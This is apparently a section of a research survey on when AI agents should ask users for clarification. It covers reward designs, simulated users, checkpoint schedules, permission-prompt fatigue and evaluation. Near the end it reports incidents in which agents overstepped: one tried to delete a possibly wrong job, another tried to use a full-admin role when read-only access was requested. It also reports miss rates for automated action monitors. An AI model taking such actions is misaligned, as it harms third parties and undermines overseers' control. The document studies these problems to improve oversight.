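Rating a model's response by what follows it produced better questions than ordinary ratings did for all three models. Some of the improvement may come from hints by the simulated users, who knew the answer they wanted. With Llama 2, asking raised the score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on requests with only one answer, where there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues discarded user replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities.

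The model in the last row learned much less about when to ask. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of requests. If it had picked the same number of requests at random, it would have scored 23.4 instead of 24.3. Its choices agreed with human judgments of which requests were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

The rule for ties also puts almost no value on the user's time. If 99 out of 100 people mean the same thing, the rule still favors asking, because a question satisfies one more person. In an office, an agent trained this way would tend to ask about every file name.

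### Putting a price on each question

Later work keeps the idea of judging a question by its results and adds a price. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, use this reward:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The last term is there because a model can also avoid asking by answering several readings at once, which makes the answer longer. Without that option, the model does best by asking whenever it expects the reply to raise accuracy by more than α.

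If the penalty for asking a question is badly chosen, the agent learns to ask too much or too little. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct email to a supplier and 0 for a wrong one, and gets the email right 60% of the time without asking. A question about the delivery date raises this to 90%, a second about the quantity to 95%, and a third about the greeting to 96%. The table shows the expected reward for each number of questions.

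| Penalty per question | None | One | Two | Three | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.600 | 0.895 | 0.940 | 0.945 | To ask all three |
| 0.017 | 0.600 | 0.883 | 0.917 | 0.910 | To ask about the date and the quantity |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.660 | To ask only about the date |
| 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.150 | −0.240 | To guess |

With the lowest penalty, the agent asks the user even about the greeting, for a gain of one percentage point, while with the highest it never asks and gets four emails in ten wrong. The right penalty is c/L. In the working day described earlier, that is 1/60 (about 0.017) for an email and 1/2 for a file name.

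A builder who gives every task a reward of 1 and every question the same penalty ignores that a wrong email wastes more of the user's time than a bad file name. A question that raises the chance of a good file name by 20 percentage points would then earn four times as much as one that raises the chance of a correct email by 5, although the file name question saves the user 0.4 minutes and the email question saves three.

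Berant and colleagues include the penalties α and β in the model's input so that one model can learn to work with different penalties. They simulate many conversations about each request, using several settings of the penalties. For each setting, they find the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all readings of the request, then fine-tune the model on the best conversations that follow that sequence. They average across readings because a lucky guess can get a higher reward than a sensible question.

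They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on ambiguous and clear factual questions. It asked in 55% of conversations when asking carried no penalty (α = 0), 43% when α was 2, and 18% when α was 20. Without such training, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly asked more often as α rose, in 24%, 34% and 50% of conversations, while Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, going from 34% to 22%. The trained model also handled values of α that weren't in its training data, but it was less reliable on individual requests. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best course of action, the model made the correct change in 45% of cases on these factual questions and 62% on questions about financial documents.

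### Rewarding the result, the questions and the fit

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, extend this approach to agents that use tools. They start with coding and research tasks that have precise instructions, and have a language model make the instructions vague. The coding instructions shrink from an average of 194 words to 11. A simulated user who has the full version answers the agent's questions. The reward is the sum of three parts:

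- *Task success*: a score for the result, such as whether the agent found the right functions in the code.
- *Questions*: +0.05 if the full instructions answer everything the agent asked, −0.1 for each question the user can't answer, and −0.5 for each one that would make the user do extra work, such as inspecting the code.
- *Fit*: +0.05 if the agent respects the user's stated preference, and a penalty if it doesn't.

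The penalties for not matching a user's preferences vary widely. If a user wants no questions, the agent loses a full point for asking any, as much as for failing the task. If a user wants at least three, the agent loses a point for each missing question. If a user wants the agent to try first and ask only when stuck, it loses 0.1 for a premature question.

Sun and colleagues use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the algorithm makes the actions in above-average attempts more probable. Before comparing the attempts, it limits each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1. Bonuses therefore add nothing to an attempt with a perfect result, and once penalties have reduced a total to 0, more bad questions do not lower it further.

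The table shows results on vague coding tasks for agents built on Seed-OSS-36B, an open model. The middle column gives the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user. A session doesn't count toward that share if the agent gave a wrong answer without asking anything.

| Reward | Found the right code (F1) | Little effort for the user | Followed the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
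| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task success and fit | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Task success and questions | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

An agent rewarded only for task success found the right code just as often but followed preferences less than before training. In a preliminary test without bonuses or penalties, the agent asked an average of 4.65 questions, about half of them good. Penalties reduced the average to 0.81, with 90% of the questions good. Adding the bonuses raised these figures to 1.10 and 93%.

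The score for following preferences counts only sessions in which the agent asked something, so an agent gets no credit for asking nothing when a user dislikes questions. After training, the agent asked at least one question in every vague coding task, up from half, so it may not have learned to leave such users alone.

Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents on 100 coding tasks. The trained agent's average rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. In 79% of sessions, participants said the trained agent asked about the right number of questions. Some still complained of excessive or generic questions, and it asked more high-effort questions than the untrained model despite the penalty. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between the effort their simulator estimates and the effort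 people experience.

### Scoring each question by the reply

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so a useless question in a successful attempt is rewarded as much as the question that made it succeed. *Information gain* gives each question its own score, based on how much the user's reply helps predict what the user wants.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a separate model, the clarifier, to decide after each tool call whether to ask the user something. During training, the builder knows the user's true goal. The reward for a question is

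reward = [log P(goal, given the context, question and reply) − log P(goal, given the context)] / n

where n is the number of pieces of text in the description of the goal. If the exchange raises the probability of every piece from 0.2 to 0.3, the reward is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the clarifier stays silent, nothing changes and the reward is zero. By Bayes' rule, the part in square brackets also measures how much likelier this reply is from a user with this goal than from users in general. A reply that anybody might have given is therefore worth nothing.

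Deng and colleagues use a strict simulated user, which gives details only in response to a specific and relevant question. A more helpful simulated user would reveal the whole goal when asked "Can you tell me more?", and the clarifier would learn to ask that every time.

They tested the clarifier on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Without a clarifier, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks, averaged over shops and airlines. With an untrained clarifier, which asked 4.2 questions per task, it completed 14.9%. With a clarifier trained on a language model's ratings of its questions, it completed 13.2%. Training on information gain reduced the number of questions to 1.3 per task and raised success to 17.8%. The improvement is small, about two more tasks out of 115 for shops and one or two out of 50 for airlines. The reward doesn't count the user's time, so any question that makes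 the goal even slightly easier to predict scores higher than asking nothing.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, add a separate reward for the decision to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, combines three terms: the accuracy of the final answer, 0.3 times the information gain of each question, and a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous:

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
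|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The agent gets no bonus for staying silent on a clear request, which lowers how doubtful it has to be before asking is the better choice. If p is the probability that the request is ambiguous, the expected bonus is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for staying silent. Considering only this bonus, asking is better when p is above one third. If silence on a clear request also got a bonus of 0.3, p would have to be above one half. CIGAsk therefore makes a missed question twice as bad as a needless one, for every user and every task.

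CIGAsk measures information gain by comparing the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply. In one case, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, received a slightly reworded request, and answered 131,028. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the correct figure of 73,260.

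The table shows what each reward contributed on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents. All four versions use Qwen2.5-7B and reward a correct final answer.

| Additional rewards | Answer accuracy (F1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus for when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
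| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus had by far the larger effect on when the agent asked. Instructions alone worked poorly, since an untrained model, when given the choice, asked more often about clear requests (41%) than ambiguous ones (33%).

Even the full method asks many needless questions. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests, the trained agent would ask for clarification on roughly 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, it did much better, with roughly 13 ambiguous and 3 clear. All these figures come from single training runs, so differences of a few points may be chance.

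CIGAsk calculates information gain with a frozen copy of the model. Deng and colleagues instead use the model being trained. When Li and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.607, which they attribute to the measure shifting whenever the model changes. CIGAsk also needs somebody to label each training request as ambiguous or clear. This would be hard for office work, because the same request can be clear to a colleague and ambiguous to an agent.

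Neither method directly teaches an agent when to end a long series of questions. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this for medical diagnosis. It takes conversations in which the latest question and answer sharply raise the chance of a correct diagnosis, then replaces that exchange with one that leaves the chance below 30%. The model learns to stop in the original conversation and continue in the altered one. Because the two differ in only one exchange, it can't rely on a shortcut such as stopping when the conversation is long. In an optional second stage, the model earns +1 for stopping once the chance of success reaches 50%, or for continuing below that, and −1 otherwise. This cutoff also assumes how bad a mistake is compared with another question, and if a wrong email is sixty times as bad as a question, 50% is far too early to stop.

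### Rewriting the instructions instead of the model

A builder who can't train the model can still improve its instructions. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, for agents that can either ask a question in plain text or generate a form for the user to fill in. The simulated users have four personas, which affect how they like to communicate and what they disclose. The users give only the least sensitive information that answers the question, and refuse if they have nothing suitable.

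In each round, the agent works through a batch of tasks. The same language model then reads the scores, transcripts and full task descriptions, and proposes an edit to the instructions. The agent repeats the batch with the edited instructions. If it completes more of the work, it also tries a separate set of validation tasks. The edit becomes part of the best version only if the agent beats the previous best validation score.

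Plain text often helped agents complete tasks, while forms produced better replies and suited the personas better. Having both worked best in most settings, and the edited instructions achieved the highest task success in the settings Ma and colleagues evaluated. But an edit is judged only on whether it improves task success, so it can pass even if it makes the agent pester people. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for question quality and personal fit may fall. They also call the improvement on the validation tasks guaranteed, but only the measured score is guaranteed to improve. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, a useless edit can pass by luck.

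### When the simulated user is too helpful

All of these methods rely on simulated users, which can distort training if they are too helpful. If a simulated user answers every question fully, the agent learns to expect too much from asking. If it also volunteers details a real person would leave out, the agent gets little practice at noticing what is missing.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simulated users change an agent's success rate. A GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the user. Two small open models made the tasks too hard instead, reducing success by about 15 points.

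The best evidence that the choice of simulated user affects training comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained several copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user, and another was the same model further trained on what real people had typed to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the first simulator won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which was no measurable improvement. The assistant trained with the second, more realistic simulator won 58%.

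On a separate benchmark, using a larger model for role-playing didn't help, but using a larger version of the realistic simulator did. The realistic simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and editing, and was not statistically detectable in mathematics and coding. The conversations didn't involve tools, so the result may not apply to agents that send emails or edit files.

A simulated user can also be too weak to train an agent well. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a three-billion-parameter model as CIGAsk's simulated user, the agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. The small model's reply matched the user's intention in only one of the eight cases checked. A seven-billion-parameter model got all eight right and trained the agent almost as well as GPT-4o.

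Phan and colleagues built MIMESIS, a user simulator, to behave more like a person. They trained it on human conversations and on people's own accounts of why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They then rewarded it for reproducing 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as hiding the criteria for a good result, changing the requirements gradually, and refusing to clarify. Agents trained with MIMESIS did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with nine simulators that neither group had seen in training, and this held for all nine. Phan and colleagues didn't test these agents with people.

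MIMESIS also generates the simulated user's private thoughts, which a second model turns into coaching notes for the agent during training. This could help with complaints that users never type, provided the generated thoughts resemble real ones. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which has a similar aim, trains simulators to rate the assistant as well as talk to it. Their ratings match real users' ratings better than those of a model that is only prompted to role-play.

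Making the simulated user less forthcoming isn't enough to teach an agent when to ask. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced random sentences in a simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]". When 40% of sentences were masked, the success rate of an agent trained on full replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on customer-service tasks. An agent trained on masked replies reached 39.2% under the same conditions. Telling agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a masked reply, but changed their success rates by less than two percentage points in either direction.

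The agents were asking at the wrong moments. Bao and colleagues returned to points where masking had removed something important and found that one request there recovered far more than asking after every masked reply. Their method, STAGPO, therefore gives credit to individual steps. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is filling the gap. The algorithm then compares steps from different attempts that reached the same situation, so asking for a missing date can earn more credit than repeating a failed search.

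On booking tasks with masked replies, STAGPO raised the success rate of a two-billion-parameter model to 76.8%, compared with 72.0% for GRPO. Bao and colleagues dismiss smaller differences elsewhere in the paper because three runs of one set-up differed by up to 6.1 points. The 4.8-point gain is also within that range, so the experiment needs repeating. A user whose replies are masked is an odd stand-in for a reticent one, since this user did give the information and doesn't object to repeating it.

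### One policy for everyone, or one for each user

Most of these methods learn a single policy for all users. Zhang and colleagues' simulated raters differ in what they mean by a request but not in how much they mind being asked a question. CIGAsk, CaRT, STAGPO and Deng and colleagues' clarifier have no input for a user's tolerance for questions, and Ma and colleagues produce one set of instructions for all four personas. Agents trained with MIMESIS encounter more varied user behaviour, but can judge a user only from the current conversation.

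The other two methods do adapt to the individual if somebody supplies the preference. Sun and colleagues' agent follows stated preferences, including eight kinds it wasn't trained on. But those eight all concern the form of a question, such as writing it in Italian or including a joke, so they don't show that the agent could follow a new preference about when to ask. Berant and colleagues give their model a number that sets the penalty for asking a question, and leave inferring that number from a user's feedback to future work.

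That number could be the estimate of c inferred from the user's complaints. A builder could also train a reward model on the complaints, treating each as a choice between asking and acting. But if half of the users want to see routine emails and half don't, the model learns to score both choices equally. Adding each user's estimated c to the input resolves the conflict, because the model can then distinguish the first group, which has a low c, from the second, which has a high one.

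In reinforcement learning, a builder could measure the reward in minutes, subtracting the time lost to mistakes and c minutes for each question. Training would use many values of c, and in use the software would give the model the current estimate of c, such as the 1.4 minutes inferred earlier from one complaint of each kind. Berant and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to respond to such a number, though their experiments allowed at most one question per conversation and included no actions that could do harm. The simulated mistakes would also need to lose realistic amounts of time, or the agent would not learn to treat emails and file names differently.

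## Previews, batching, undo and the actions that always need approval

An agent trained to choose between asking and acting has only those two options, but the product around it can add better ones. When the supplier proposed a two-week delay, the agent could have saved an acceptance email in the drafts folder. The user could then have read it between other tasks, and no email would have gone out unseen.

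### Alternatives to asking and acting

Which alternative suits an action depends mainly on whether the user can undo a mistake and whether the work can wait.

| Alternative | Example | Can the user undo a mistake? | Can the work wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without sending | Leave the reply to the supplier in the drafts folder | No, once the email has gone | Yes |
| Offer undo | Hold an email for ten minutes with a "cancel" button | Only until the time runs out | For a few minutes |
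| Act and report | Rename 20 files, then list the old and new names | Yes, in seconds | It doesn't have to |
| State an assumption | Start a report on "last quarter" and say which months that covers | Yes, but the price rises as the work goes on | It doesn't have to |
| Group questions | Ask six small questions together at noon | Either way, because nothing happens until the user answers | For some hours |

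Drafting a reply for approval works badly when the supplier needs an answer within the hour and the user is on a plane. The agent can then take a smaller step, such as telling the supplier that the company will answer tomorrow. This gives the user more time to respond, much as the Electric Elves did by postponing a meeting. If that isn't enough, the agent has to interrupt the user, and the builder should decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers.

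An undo button is better than a question only if the user notices enough of the mistakes in time. In the working day described earlier, a question takes one minute, and an email that the user hasn't seen has an expected loss of three minutes. Suppose the agent holds each email for ten minutes and shows a notice that takes 0.2 minutes to read. If the user catches half of the mistakes, the total is 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 minutes, which is worse than asking. Assuming that a user who is asked would catch every mistake, holding the email is better only if the user catches more than 73% of them during the hold, and someone in a meeting will catch none.

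Acting first and reporting afterward suits work that leaves a good record. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode the agent edits files inside a project without approval or an automated check, because the developer can review the edits through version control. A user who handles correspondence has no such record unless the builder provides one. The agent's report should list the largest changes first, since many users will read only the top.

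The agent should state its assumption before starting the work. The user can read it in a few seconds and has to reply only if it is wrong.

Grouping questions means the user switches tasks less often. Suppose the user spends 40 seconds switching to a question and back, and 20 seconds answering it. Six separate questions take six minutes, but six together take 40 + 6 × 20 = 160 seconds, or about 27 seconds each. It is then worth asking about smaller risks, but still not about a file name, where the expected loss from guessing is 24 seconds. A question about what a report is for shouldn't wait for the group, since early answers help most.

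### How often to check a long task

In a long task, one early mistake can spoil every later step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate when an agent should pause for the user to check its progress. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

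When something went wrong, participants usually checked whether the result was right, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem, told the agent how to correct it, and then waited while the agent redid everything from the faulty step onwards.

The model gives each step a probability of being right, and assumes that after one mistake every later result is wrong too. If the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish is

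T = confirm + P(no mistake) × R(j) + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first mistake at m) × (diagnose + correct + redo + R(m − 1))

R(j) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step j. A program works backwards from the last step, choosing the next checkpoint that makes T smallest.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that in an eight-step task the user needs 10 seconds to confirm a result and 2 seconds to inspect each step, and the agent needs 20 seconds to redo a step. The table shows the seconds spent on checking and repair if the agent makes at most one mistake. It leaves out the time to explain the correction, which is the same in both columns.

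| Where the mistake is | Check only at the end | Also check after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 | 20 |
| Step 2 | 164 | 94 |
| Step 7 | 74 | 76 |

The extra check saves over a minute if the mistake comes early, and otherwise wastes a little time. A less reliable agent therefore needs more checks. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step was right 70% of the time, and only one check, at the end, when each step was right 99% of the time.

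They then had 48 people from a university supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The agent made a planted mistake at the same point both times.

The checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for the game and 7.5% for image editing. As in the example, the effect depended on when the mistake occurred. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% for early mistakes and 2% for those in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

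Two features of the experiment favour checkpoints. First, every task in the time comparison contained a mistake. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, the agent would complete about a third of tasks without one, and extra checks on those tasks only add time. Second, participants had nothing else to do and spent 78% of their time waiting for the agent. A user who is doing other work has to stop for every checkpoint, which in the model means a longer confirmation time and fewer checks.

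In simulations, checking at random steps was almost as fast as following the model's schedule, as long as the rate of checks was right. All the steps within a task were equally reliable and took equally long to redo, so the exact placement of checks made little difference. In office work, nine steps may prepare an invoice and the tenth may pay it. The model counts only time, so it doesn't prioritize a check before the payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and other risks to the calculation, and exploring mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

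Some participants thought filling a shopping cart was too trivial to need checks along the way, although agents often got it wrong. An agent that checks as often as its error rate justifies may therefore get complaints about over-asking from users who don't know how often it makes mistakes.

### Approvals that people stop reading

Checks also lose value if there are too many of them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

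Part of the gap is reasonable, because most prompts concern routine commands, while a task may have several good approaches. A user may also reject a plan only to change a detail. Even so, people seem to engage more with a preview of the whole approach than with a long series of single commands. This is consistent with SWE-chat, where interruptions cluster at the end of planning.

Users who are tired of prompts also switch them off, and can lose the useful ones along with the needless ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and some of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

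Anthropic also tested how well people review prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a language model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have blocked 943 (89.6%), only 6 more than the check alone.

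Anthropic was testing its own product, and used the results to justify making the automated check the default for most plans. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data might well do better. The drop from 17% to 5% may not be due only to fatigue, because each tester saw just one dangerous command, and people who click through prompts without reading them may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

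The 89% may also overstate how well the automated check works, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic had tested an earlier version on 52 real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and it missed 17% of them. That version also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

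*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak on Cursor's website, describes a similar check in the company's code editor. The check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent receives an explanation for each block and can often find a safer way to continue without interrupting the user. About 7% of chats contain at least one interruption.

Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Comparing that with the 7% would exaggerate the improvement, because the 40% is a share of actions and the 7% is a share of chats. Gomes and McPeak also give no figure for risky actions that the check lets through, so it is unclear whether interruptions fell because the check is more accurate or because it is more permissive.

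Both checks screen mainly for security risks and destructive actions. They could easily let through a polite email that accepts a two-week delay, so an agent that handles correspondence would need a check that also screens for commitments.

### What complaints should not change

A builder who learns from complaints lets users reduce the number of questions. For three kinds of action, complaints alone shouldn't have that effect.

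*Actions that harm others.* An asking threshold balances the user's time against the user's own loss. If the agent deletes a colleague's files, the colleague bears the loss but isn't part of the conversation, so the log may contain no complaint. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. Even if this user dislikes being asked questions, that isn't evidence of how the job's owner would feel.

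*Actions beyond the user's authority.* An employee can tell an agent to stop asking about purchase orders but can't waive a manager's signature, so the agent still needs the manager's approval. An agent can also take more authority than its task requires. An employee at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control before an automated check stopped it.

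Some actions, such as signing a contract, cannot be undone and could do great damage. Suppose a mistake in a contract would lose the user 10,000 minutes, about a month of work. For a user whose threshold is 1.4 minutes, the agent could sign without asking if its chance of error were below 0.014%. To be 95% sure of that, the builder would need to see about 21,000 contracts in a row without a mistake. One user's feedback can't provide that much evidence, and the first complaint would come after the damage.

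Software outside the model should therefore check each action, just before it runs, against a list of actions that always need approval, whatever threshold the agent has learned for asking. Users' complaints can add actions to this list but shouldn't remove any. Complaints about these approval requests can still lead to shorter or better-timed ones.

Anthropic has a comparable feature called "hard denies", which are actions the automated check is designed never to approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. The user still decides, but has to take a deliberate step, and a series of impatient replies doesn't count as one. When the limit protects an employer or a third party, they should decide whether to lift it.

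The software also needs a strict standard for what counts as approval. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 real actions, the automated check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the project's version history. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. For anything on the fixed list, the user should approve the particular action, including its recipient or target.

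### What the developers' rules require

Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidance on when their models should check with the user. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. The user's permission covers the routine payment, but new bank details raise the chance of error, and the money may be hard to recover.

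OpenAI also limits what a model may learn from past behaviour. A request made in one situation doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. An agent following these rules would not conclude from "just pick one" that the user is tired of all questions.

Some of OpenAI's guidance calls for a question even when the request is clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the model should check with the user when they might not endorse a request on reflection, such as sending an angry email. It should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The agent can therefore suggest waiting, but the user decides whether to send the email.

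OpenAI has also moved its rule about controlling side effects from the Spec's highest level, which users can't override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change. It seems reasonable for mistakes that affect only the user, because an explicit instruction is much better evidence of what the user wants than a few complaints. The change would be a poor way to protect a colleague's files, but the Spec's absolute prohibitions remain, and under a new note, the model must not get around restrictions by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

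*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, focuses more on the drawbacks of stopping. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid waiting for a person, such as asking a question while it continues other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic considers a pause most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

Under either document, the agent should name the file without asking. The email to the supplier is less clear. OpenAI's guidance covers it if accepting the delay counts as expensive. Anthropic's advice on destructive actions fits it less well, because the email destroys nothing, although it commits the company and the agent can't take it back. Neither company says how large a possible loss has to be before the model should stop, so a builder still needs an estimate of L and a threshold for each user. A model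 may also not follow these rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Keeping people involved

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi worry that agents push people out of the loop.

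The experiment with paid testers supports Anthropic's argument about individual prompts, but it doesn't resolve the concern about keeping users in the loop. Prompts also let users see what an agent is doing, and without them, a user may not learn about a bad decision until someone else complains. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run unattended for hours.

Reducing the number of prompts won't be enough to make people read them. Even early in a session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. The request has to make the danger easy to see, and an automated check should also run, in case the user misses it.

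Users reject plans at a high rate, which suggests that reviewing plans is a better use of their attention. The agent could show the user one plan in the morning, then stop only for the few actions on the fixed list or above the user's threshold. The approval request for the supplier email should begin with "This accepts a two-week delay" and show the full draft underneath, so that the user sees the commitment before reaching the "send" button.

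## Testing whether the agent asks when it should

An agent can get worse while its questions and its users' complaints both decrease, so counting them, the easiest way to judge an agent, can mislead. If an agent stops showing supplier emails to the user, it immediately asks fewer questions. It may also get fewer complaints, because users can't object to a bad email they never noticed.

### Why fewer complaints can be a bad sign

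Most dissatisfied users don't complain. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a mainstream Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. Users repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times, but complained only 199 times and clicked "dislike" 65 times. In a separate sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of the conversations ended right after a poor reply to the complaint. An agent can therefore lower its complaint count by driving users away. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports that inexperienced users often abandoned a chatbot because they didn't realise they could give it feedback.

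Other users stay but miss the mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but not for long. They found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the visible failure came immediately before, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

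A clearer display may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned display of an agent's work with 12 participants. They found errors faster with the new display but were hardly more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Counting questions is no better, because users can switch them off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. If fewer questions meant a better score, the agents in those 80 reports would score perfectly because they asked none.

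### Two error rates for each user

A *needless question* is one the agent asks when q × L, the expected loss from acting, is below the user's c. A *missed question* is an action the agent takes without asking when q × L is above c. A tester who knows c, or sets it for a simulated user, can calculate two rates:

- needless-question rate = needless questions / decisions the user would have left to the agent
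- missed-question rate = missed questions / decisions at which the user wanted a question

If an agent asks at random moments, the two rates add up to 100% on average, however often it asks. The average sum falls below 100% only if the agent chooses when to ask better than chance.

The rates also need weights, because some errors waste more time than others. A needless question wastes c − q × L minutes, and a missed question wastes q × L − c.

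Suppose two people each have 100 files to rename and ten client emails to send in a week. As in the working day described earlier, the expected loss is 0.4 minutes for guessing a file name and 3 minutes for sending an email the user hasn't seen. User A is in meetings all week and has a c of 5 minutes. User B likes to be consulted and has a c of 0.2 minutes. The agent asks both of them about every email and never about a file name.

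| | c | Needless questions | Missed questions | Minutes wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 × (5 − 3) = 20 |
| User B | 0.2 | 0 | 100 | 100 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 20 |
| A user with the average c | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who tests the agent against the average c will find no errors, although it asks user A too much and user B too little. Unweighted error rates are also misleading, because user A's needless-question rate is 9% and user B's missed-question rate is 91%, yet each user loses 20 minutes. The developer should report both kinds of error for each user, in minutes, and look at the worst-served users as well as the average. The developer should also count actions that always need approval separately, and treat any miss there as a failure, however few minutes it wasted.

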